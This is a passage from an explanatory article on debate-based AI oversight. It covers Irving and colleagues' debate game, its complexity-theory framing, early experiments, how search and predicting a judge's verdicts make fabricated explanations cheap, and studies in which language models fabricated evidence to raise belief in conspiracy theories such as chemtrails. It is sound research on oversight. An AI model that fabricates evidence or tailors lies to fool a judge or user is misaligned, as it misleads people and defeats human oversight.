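# Can AI systems make fabricated explanations as persuasive as true ones? The question behind debate-based oversight

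## How debate between AI systems is supposed to help a human judge

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers a person cannot check directly. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue over their answers before a judge, and training rewards the system that the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of the methods researchers call scalable oversight, which let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system.

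Debate assumes that a false case is harder to defend than to refute when an equally capable opponent can respond. That assumption is less plausible if an AI system can easily produce convincing false explanations.

Debate is still mostly a research subject. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method of this kind in production. However, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a similar technique in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

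### Answers that people cannot check

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People score or rank the outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the chatbot learns to produce whatever the second model scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that when they can't, the training rewards answers for sounding true. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes that a system trained only on human ratings may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

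*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company might have broken. Checking even this short list of answers means reading the records. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups, pick the most surprising one and write it up as if it had planned that analysis from the start. An expert could read the finished paper closely and still miss this.

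Asking an AI system to explain its answer helps a human judge less than one would hope. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and that reading an argument one could not have produced is not enough to decide whether to accept its conclusion.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described levels of difficulty in judging an answer. At the easiest level, a person can judge the result directly, as someone who is bad at gymnastics can still recognise a graceful flip. Other answers look fine but have a hidden flaw that somebody else needs to point out. Sometimes the person can't judge the alleged flaw either, and needs to hear the reply to it, or the reply to that reply. Irving had been thinking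 about training one module to explain answers and another to explain the explanations, but the scheme seemed needlessly complicated. His view changed after AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that grew strong partly by searching through possible games. If each new module had to find flaws in the previous one's output, the scheme became a two-player game, which machine learning was already very good at playing.

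### The game and its central claim

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

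The judge also needs an instruction, which Irving and colleagues suggest could be as simple as rewarding the debater who said the most useful true thing. Both debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, so neither has an edge in ability. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the verdicts and judge most of the games. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the opening answer, on the theory that the debater learned to open with answers it could defend.

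Nobody in this game has to argue for a falsehood. A barrister or a student debater may draw the wrong side, but these debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the true one. (The experiments below depart from this and assign one player to lie, since a test needs a liar.)

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. They also hope that training can get close to such an equilibrium and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures. They do not claim to have proved the central claim for human judges, and they describe whether it holds in a given setting as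 an "empirical" question.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving explained why lying in a debate might be hard. He described two people who knew quantum computing debating, before a judge who did not, whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. A debater who misdefines a term loses at once, because the opponent can point to an encyclopedia entry, so the liar has to start close to the truth and drift away from it gradually. The honest debater responds by asking for specifics, such as the algorithm quantum computers would use. A liar who replies that one probably exists looks weak, while a liar who invents one has committed to details, which lets the honest debater trace the error to a line of algebra that the judge can check.

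The liar's story has to hold up at every level of detail, so the honest debater can win by exposing a single flaw. This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. If either fails, a well-made false story does as well as a true one, and the verdict is no evidence of which story is true.

### Why a short debate can stand for a large argument

The standard example from Irving and colleagues asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would pick Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, Alice has nothing to add, and Bali wins. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Ending it when the judge first felt sure would have been a mistake,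 because the judge could have felt sure of Bali and then of Alaska before hearing about the expedited passport, and at least one of those answers was wrong.

A thorough comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, prices, jet lag, weather and much else, with replies to each point and replies to those, forming a tree with an enormous number of branches. The debate follows one path through the tree. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* sketches another, in which the Alaska side objects that Bali is too hot, hears that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, replies that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and is told that it is January. The Alaska side loses on that path too. If the Alaska side debates well and chose the passport objection as its best chance, losing with that objection is evidence that it would have lost with the others. This inference is only as reliable as the debaters'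 predictions of which lines of argument will win.

By the same reasoning, an amateur can learn something from a game of Go between two professionals. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, and nobody can examine them all, but the amateur can count the score at the end of one well-played game.

This leads to some rules that would be odd in ordinary conversation. A debater who drops a line of argument loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, however many the opponent made. Without that rule, the debate would have to cover every branch again.

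To see how debate can help a judge, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some number x. Testing one number is quick, but there may be far too many to test. One AI, Alice, states a total, along with counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too, and the other AI, Bob, identifies a false one. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again identifies a false count, and they repeat this until the range holds a single number, which the judge tests.

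There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. The first count is correct, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice now has to account for three primes where there are only two, so she claims one between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16. Bob picks 13 to 16. Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, Bob picks 15–16, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. If Alice had given the true total, Bob could not have won, because she could have defended any half he picked with a true count.

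Debate's advantage grows with the size of the problem. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which is far too many to carry out. The debate takes 200 halvings, and the judge does some addition and tests one number.

Halving also works for checking a long simulation, as long as no step involves chance. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until they reach a single step. The method fails when steps involve chance, because a dishonest Alice can choose the random fluctuations so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

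### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and his co-authors stated the power of the game in the language of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If one debater may hand the judge a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) accept. That gives NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. With an opponent who may reply y, the condition becomes

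∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or in words: Alice has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula and allows harder questions. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a board game with a limit on its length is in PSPACE, and so is the prime count.

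By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) restates the core of this result as the claim that a debater who proposes and defends an answer has a winning strategy if and only if the answer is correct. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result describes PSPACE problems by formulas with the same alternating structure as a debate. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and others in 1981.

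The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime example, Bob must know which half is false, but with ordinary computing power he might be sure that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is. The theorem also assumes that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake, whereas Irving and colleagues worried that real people may believe whatever they want to hear. They called the complexity results only analogies, and put models without these idealisations first on their list of future work.

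Lechner and colleagues raise a different objection, that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's rule in advance and have to learn from the verdicts. They construct cases where two opposed debaters cannot learn the correct answers, while two cooperating ones learn them after a constant number of mistakes. The 2018 proposal included a less formal version of this worry. Both debaters might become honest and, without practice, forget how to expose lies. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

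### The first experiments

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious argument, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from 6 nonzero pixels chosen at random, or from 4 in a second version, and it did this poorly. The two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen all 6 or all 4. The debaters were search programs rather than trained models. They could consult the judge directly and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so the experiment approximates strong play.

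In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before play began, and the judge decided which of the two claimed digits better fitted the revealed pixels. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and won the image if it won any of those games. In the harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

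| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the lie | Debate, liar names one digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018) offers an intuition for the gain. An image probably contains more pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie, so a selection made half honestly and half maliciously still helps the judge more than a random one.

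The headline figures, 88.9% and 85.2%, slightly overstate the method's benefit because the unaided judge picks from ten digits, while the judge in the main version compares only two. The middle column is a closer comparison because it keeps the ten-way choice. Its gains are 15 and 11.5 percentage points, against 29.5 and 37 in the last column, so much of the honest side's advantage came from making the liar commit to one digit. The order of play also mattered. With 4 pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first, which is hardly better than the judge did on random pixels.

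The MNIST experiment is also limited as evidence about fabrication, because the liar could choose which pixels to reveal but could not forge them. Irving and colleagues say the method requires any evidence the debaters reveal to be genuine, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

"AI safety via debate" also describes a website built for a game in which human players could lie. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters talk freely, draw rectangles to show where things are, and may each reveal one true pixel in the whole game. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't concede that it is a cat's eye, so he says it is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the rectangle. Bob has to keep lying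 until the two disagree about a particular pixel and Alice reveals it. One pixel each is enough to test many claims, because a debater who lets a claim about a colour pass without revealing the pixel has in effect admitted that the claim is true.

The honest player usually won, but these were informal games at OpenAI, and neither the paper nor the post gives the number played. OpenAI mentions that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie on the spot. Some of the honest side's advantage therefore came from how slowly people invent lies, and a language model has no obvious handicap of that sort. Revealing a pixel can settle what colour a spot is, but two debaters who agree on the colour can still disagree about whether the spot belongs to an eye or a lawn.

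### Judges, consultants and hidden texts

Later experiments used ordinary language. In these experiments, the judge is the human or weaker AI model that reads the arguments and decides who is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, with a person facing one expert who knows more and may not be honest. Zhang and colleagues point out that questioning a chatbot about its own answer has the same structure. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues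 (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, warn that consultancy is probably an easy condition to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer so often, so they also compare debate with a judge who answers alone.

The experiments also need debaters who know more than the judge, on questions whose answers the experimenters already have. The common solution, called information asymmetry, is to show the debaters evidence, such as a text, that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories, which only the debaters had read. The judge saw just their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as verbatim. Because the events were fictional, the judge could not answer from general knowledge.

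Hiding a text from the judge makes the debaters better informed than the judge, but not better at reasoning. Kenton and colleagues call this limit on the judge artificial, and expect the long-run gap between people and advanced AI to include mathematics, logic and creativity as well as facts. Verified quotations also restrict a debater who is lying, who can quote selectively and misinterpret the text but cannot invent a passage. Carro and colleagues give their debaters no private text. They have a strong model argue both sides of scientific and technological questions to people without expertise in the subject, so a debater can support a false answer with made-up facts.

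## What it would mean for a fabricated explanation to persuade as well as a true one

A debater who makes up facts quickly and convincingly may still lose. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case to support a legal argument. Inventing the case takes no longer than describing a real one, and a reader without legal training may believe it just as readily. But an opponent who searches the court records finds no such case, and the argument loses its support.

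The fear that AI can make falsehood as persuasive as truth involves three separate questions: whether a system can produce a false account as easily as a true one, whether the false account convinces an unaided judge as often, and whether it still convinces the judge after a capable opponent has attacked it. The invented court case is as easy to produce as a true account and convinces an unaided judge as often, but it no longer convinces the judge after such an attack.

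Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This claim concerns only whether a lie survives an opponent's challenge. Debate could work even if lies took no effort to make and fooled every unaided judge, as long as opponents reliably exposed them. A lie that no opponent could refute would defeat debate, even if it took months to build. How much effort a lie takes and how well it persuades an unaided judge still matter, because they affect how many false explanations reach the judge and how much work the opponent has to do.

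Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". The judge sees only the arguments, so a debater who discovers a lie still has to show the judge that it is one.

### Fabrication, honest error and selective truth

A fabricated explanation rests on invented facts, or on reasoning that its author has no grounds to consider sound. Its conclusion may still be true. For example, a student who guesses the right answer to a sum and then makes up the working has fabricated an explanation for a true claim.

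A doctor who misreads a blurred scan gives a false explanation without fabricating anything. Many debate experiments can't distinguish honest mistakes from fabrication, because they assign a debater the wrong answer and count the defence of it as lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that lying also requires the liar to believe the claim is false, and that a debater who sincerely believed a wrong answer could defend it as well as an opponent defends the right one. This is a practical problem for training by self-play, because two copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, in which case neither will challenge them.

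To test whether sincerity makes models more persuasive, Carro and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on subjective questions, drawn mainly from collections of moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. A weaker model then judged debates on those questions. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own earlier answers. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model, it tended to rate the one against that model's own view higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study doesn't test whether true arguments are more persuasive than false ones.

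An author can also mislead without inventing anything. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economic model of persuasion in which nobody may lie, gives the example of an academic who would never fabricate results but presents them selectively. Similarly, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an AI debater can win with correct claims and still choose which ones to present and how to frame them.

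An explanation may even be sound without being the system's real reason for its answer. A model that has memorised the answer to a maths problem from its training data might present a valid proof that played no part in producing the answer. Accepting the proof does no harm to someone who only wants the answer, but it misleads someone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem.

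### Measuring the truth advantage

Suppose equally skilled authors write true and false explanations. Let t be the share of true explanations that a judge accepts, and f the share of false ones. The truth advantage is t − f. At zero, false explanations persuade the judge as well as true ones, and below zero they persuade better. The truth advantage is measured for one judge on one set of questions, and it may be quite different for another judge.

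If a fraction p of all the explanations are true, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted explanation is true:

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

If t = 0.80 and f = 0.75, a judge who reads 1,000 true explanations and 1,000 false ones accepts 800 of the true and 750 of the false. The chance that an accepted explanation is true is therefore 800 in 1,550, or about 52%, up from 50% before the judge read anything.

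If we now add an opponent who defeats 60% of the accepted false explanations and 10% of the accepted true ones, 300 false and 720 true explanations remain, and the chance that one of them is true rises to about 71%. The judge alone is no better at spotting a lie than before. The gain comes entirely from the opponent defeating false explanations more often than true ones. An opponent who defeated 60% of both would leave 300 false and 320 true, and the chance of truth would be 52% again.

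The truth advantage alone does not determine how likely an accepted explanation is to be true. A very sceptical judge with t = 0.10 and f = 0.05 has the same five-point advantage as the judge with 0.80 and 0.75, but an explanation that the sceptic accepts has a 67% chance of being true. That chance depends on the ratio of t to f and on the prior odds. If only one explanation in ten is true, an explanation that the more trusting judge accepts has about an 11% chance of being true, and the same opponent raises this only to 21%. Easy fabrication can therefore do damage even if no single lie becomes more convincing, because it increases the number of false explanations for every true one.

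*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure based on the ratio of two probabilities, called the agent score difference. It is the logarithm of the probability that a judge gives to a truthful agent's answer, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to a lying agent's answer. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29.

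Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to the usual measure, the judge's accuracy, because a judge can be accurate without supervising anything. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever the AI chose to argue would be very accurate. That judge would have believed a lie just as readily, so the agent score difference would be zero. The researchers acknowledge that their measure also has a weakness. Experimenters have to tell a model to lie, and the score means little unless the model imitates a dishonest system reasonably well.

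An average can also hide the cases that matter most, where the fabricated explanation is more persuasive. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of question, and the truth is 30 points ahead on the first and 20 points behind on the second. The truth would be five points ahead on average, but training on the judge's approval would reward lying on the second kind.

### How search makes fabrication cheap

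Suppose that only 5% of the accounts a system invents would convince a given judge. If the system writes 50 independent accounts, the chance that at least one would convince the judge is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The system doesn't need to get better at lying, but it does need a way to guess which account will work. A model that predicts the judge's verdicts, of the kind Irving and colleagues proposed to save human time, would provide one. The 92% figure depends on the accounts being independent, and the chance would be much lower for fifty rewordings of one bad story.

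An honest author can also search, by trying different true arguments, examples and wordings. The table assumes that 20% of true accounts and 5% of false ones would convince the judge, that both sides make the same number of attempts, and that both can recognise their best one. The last column again starts from even odds.

| Tries by each side | True side has a convincing account | False side has a convincing account | Truth advantage | Chance that an accepted account is true |
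|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 49 points | 69% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 8 points | 52% |

As each side searches through more drafts for one the judge will accept, the advantage of true accounts over fabricated ones first grows, because the honest side has more good accounts to find. After a lot of search it nearly disappears, because both sides have found an account the judge accepts. The chance that an accepted account is true falls throughout. A truth advantage measured on first drafts may therefore be a poor guide to a system that picks the best of fifty drafts.

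Search can help an opponent too. If each attempt to expose the flaw in a false account has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of fifty attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. But the opponent can also search for a bad objection that persuades the judge to reject a true account. Search improves the verdict only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an imaginary one.

### Does the truth have an edge?

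True explanations may have an advantage, partly because a lie has to fit the facts around it, as in OpenAI's cat-and-dog game, and each added detail could contradict one of them. If a lie commits its author to ten details, and each has an independent 10% chance of contradicting something the judge can check, the chance of at least one such contradiction is about 65%. If the judge can check nothing, that chance is zero, however false the details are, so the need to fit the facts limits a liar only when somebody can show those facts to the judge.

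A liar, however, can pick whichever falsehood the judge will find easiest to believe, while an honest debater has to defend what happened, even if it is strange or dull. A plane crash may have been caused by an unlikely chain of small faults, for example, when "pilot error" would be easier to believe. The liar loses much of this freedom by committing to one story, as happened in the MNIST experiment when the liar had to name a digit in advance. But a system that can predict what the judge will believe can choose the most believable story before it commits.

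We might also expect true explanations to have an advantage because more evidence should support them. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) examine how much this extra evidence helps. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists with opposite views for four historical examples each. One economist has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so the politician learns nothing from receiving them.

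The politician can do better by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The preference has nothing to do with wages, but it is easier to satisfy with 32 examples than with 8. Heckett and Conitzer analyse a more elaborate rule that marks about one in every 220 possible sets of four examples as preferred. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, about 162 of which will be preferred. The economist with 8 can form only 70 and will usually have no preferred set. If both have one, the contest is decided by a winner the politician drew at random beforehand for that pair of sets. If each economist knows which examples the other has, some rule of this type picks the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time.

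All of this depends on the politician checking all eight examples, and on an economist losing immediately if one of their examples fails. An economist who could invent examples that passed the check would have an unlimited supply, whether for seven-letter countries or any others. The politician could then learn nothing from which side had more examples, because the rule counts every example that passes, whether or not it is real.

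### Interested parties who can withhold but not lie

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI debate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, the parties can withhold information but cannot lie, because the information they provide is verifiable.

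They found that a decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about the subject and what the parties want, may not need competition. For example, a buyer who knows that a seller has tested a car's brakes, and would have published a good result, can treat silence as a bad result. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the car example, a naive buyer is safe if a rival seller has the brake test result and wants to publish it.

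A debate, in which one side's win is the other's loss, resembles this favourable case only if neither debater can invent a brake test. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two informed senders who want opposite decisions and can misreport the facts, at a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Misreporting happens in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision-maker still always chooses correctly, but Vaccari rejects these as implausible because they need beliefs that jump abruptly to deter lying. In the equilibria Vaccari defends, the senders are certain to tell the truth only when the facts are extreme, and otherwise they mix truth and lies.

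The largest lie worth telling is one that takes as much effort to fabricate as winning is worth. If winning is worth 1 and a lie of size d takes effort kd<sup>2</sup>, the limit is 1/√k. Easier fabrication means a smaller k, and cutting k to a quarter doubles the size of the largest lie worth telling.

An opponent may not help under these conditions, since the opponent can lie too. Shin found that adversarial court procedure, in which opposing parties make the case, is always better than inquisitorial procedure when information is fully verifiable. Vaccari later showed that inquisitorial procedure may be better when information is not fully verifiable. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) find that adding a second source with the opposite bias helps the person receiving the reports if that source loses enough by lying. As that loss grows, the errors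 the new source introduces disappear, while its presence continues to restrain the original source.

A newspaper that lies risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, whereas an AI debater in training risks only the penalties set by the rules. Under Irving and colleagues' original rule, a debater caught lying loses, but the expected penalty is small if the judge seldom recognises a lie. The economic models take the penalty for lying as given, but in debate it depends on whether lies go undetected.

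### When optimal debate is truthful

Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled AI debate directly in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They call a debate truth-promoting if a true answer always wins when both debaters play optimally. By default this has to hold in every possible state of the world, so success on most questions can't make up for failure on a few.

Their simplest version treats the world as a long list of features. Two debaters give numerical answers to a question, then take turns revealing N features each. The judge knows the prior odds, updates them after each revelation, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate. If the question depends on N features or fewer, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on N + 1 or more, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

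Suppose 20 fair coins all landed heads, and two debaters argue over whether they did. Each debater may reveal ten features. The honest debater shows ten heads, and the other shows things unrelated to the coins. The judge puts the chance that the remaining ten coins are all heads at 1 in 1,024 and sides with the wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey's judge makes this mistake because it updates as if nobody had selected the evidence. A more sophisticated judge would wonder why the opponent never showed a tail, when a single tail would have won the debate, and would get the answer right. Milgrom and Roberts found that this kind of sophistication matters.

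Other questions are harder for debate to settle. If the question is whether a set of hidden coins has an odd number of heads, any coin still hidden could reverse the answer, so the judge stays at 50% until the last one is revealed. If heads are rare, the judge becomes confident after each reveal that no more heads remain, and each new head makes the judge confident in the opposite answer. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a true fact that seems to disprove the true answer. The honest debater then has to spend one or more turns on facts that explain it away, and the judge runs out of patience if this happens often enough.

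Debate does better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, as when someone lists the pros and cons of a car. Both debaters should then present their strongest arguments, and the strengths add up on a logarithmic scale. But the side with more evidence can still lose if the debate is too short. Suppose the true answer has ten arguments in its favour, each of which doubles its odds, and the false answer has three, each of which cuts those odds to a quarter. Starting from even odds, all thirteen arguments favour the truth by 16 to 1. If each side has time for only three, the judge ends up at 8 to 1 against it. The honest side needs at least seven turns to come out ahead.

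Kovařík and Carey also conclude that if reversing the order in which the debaters speak greatly changes their rewards, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

None of these failures involves a false statement about a feature. Kovařík and Carey leave such lies out of the analysis because, they argue, an opponent could point to the lie, the judge could check that one feature, and the liar would be penalized. This is reasonable for pixels and coins, but less reasonable for an invented experiment or a made-up account of how a drug works, which the judge may be unable to check even if an opponent disputes it.

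A richer proposed version of the game lets debaters make broad claims, such as that a brown patch is a dog's ear. A liar can then lose by contradicting the original answer or an earlier claim, or by saying something specific enough for the judge to check. A capable liar might avoid all three by keeping the story consistent and giving only details the judge can't check.

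## How readily people believe a single AI's false explanations

The simplest test of whether false explanations persuade as well as true ones uses a single AI with no opponent. The AI argues for a claim, a person talks with it for a few minutes, and researchers compare the person's beliefs before and after. The results depend heavily on what the person already knows. People who are unsure of the answer move about as far towards a false claim as towards a true one, while people who are confident and right are harder to mislead.

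### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A language model then argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and everyone rated the theory again. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side.

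Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed by further training. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promotion, so any average advantage for the truth was probably small.

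GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had similar effects in Study 2, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant was 99% confident.

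In Study 1, people also thought more highly of the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI's, and rated it higher for giving new information and being collaborative. They judged the two AIs about equally unbiased, but their trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversations. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking AI seemed more adversarial because participants had picked theories they half believed, so it had to contradict them. But the preference for the misleading AI may not be general. When the researchers pooled all four studies and left out conversations where the model had not argued its assigned side, the debunking AI scored slightly higher on a combined rating.

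In Study 1, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the theory debunked, but in only 7% of those who heard it promoted, a difference the averages don't show. Promotion tended to convince people that the theory might be true, while debunking more often led them to reject it. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because nobody who starts above 60 can rise by 40 points and the average participant started at about 55. But if a judge has to be nearly certain before accepting an answer, large shifts matter more than the average, and true explanations may succeed more often than the averages suggest.

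### Corrections, accurate claims and refusals

After the AI promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably given them false information. A second AI then rebutted its false claims one by one. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. In Study 4 the researchers also ran corrective conversations after debunking, and the debunking's effect persisted, so the corrections did not simply push people away from whatever they had just heard.

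The corrections show that people can give up a false account after an AI has persuaded them of it. But the correcting AI had advantages that an opponent in a debate would lack. It could read the first AI's instructions to deceive, the participant already knew that the first AI had probably misled them, and the first AI could not reply.

Study 3 repeated Study 2, except that GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6. The proportion of false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, according to an automated fact-check.

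About half of the resulting gap between debunking and promotion came from conversations in which GPT-4o did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, GPT-4o never really argued for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while presenting accurate facts. In the remaining conversations, promotion kept 64% of its Study 2 effect, probably in large part because GPT-4o chose true facts that misleadingly supported the theory. Debunking was still about 3 points more effective in comparable conversations, but that difference was only just significant.

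This safeguard depends on the model recognizing which of its claims are false and following the instruction to leave them out. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say a determined actor could get around it.

In Study 4, four of the most advanced models available at the time were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were told to promote the theory.

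| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When instructed to debunk the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3, so these three models showed no consistent advantage for truth either. GPT-5.2 mostly would not promote the theories, arguing against them in 62.5% of the conversations and refusing outright in another 15.6%. Such refusals reduce the number of false explanations that reach people, but they aren't evidence that people would have recognized the explanations as false if GPT-5.2 had written them.

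In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Here the truth had a clear advantage. Debunking cut the proportion of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude and Grok raised it by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, even though both models had changed private beliefs a great deal. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. A judge who has to defend a verdict might be similarly careful, but the experiment did not test this.

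### When the truth has an advantage

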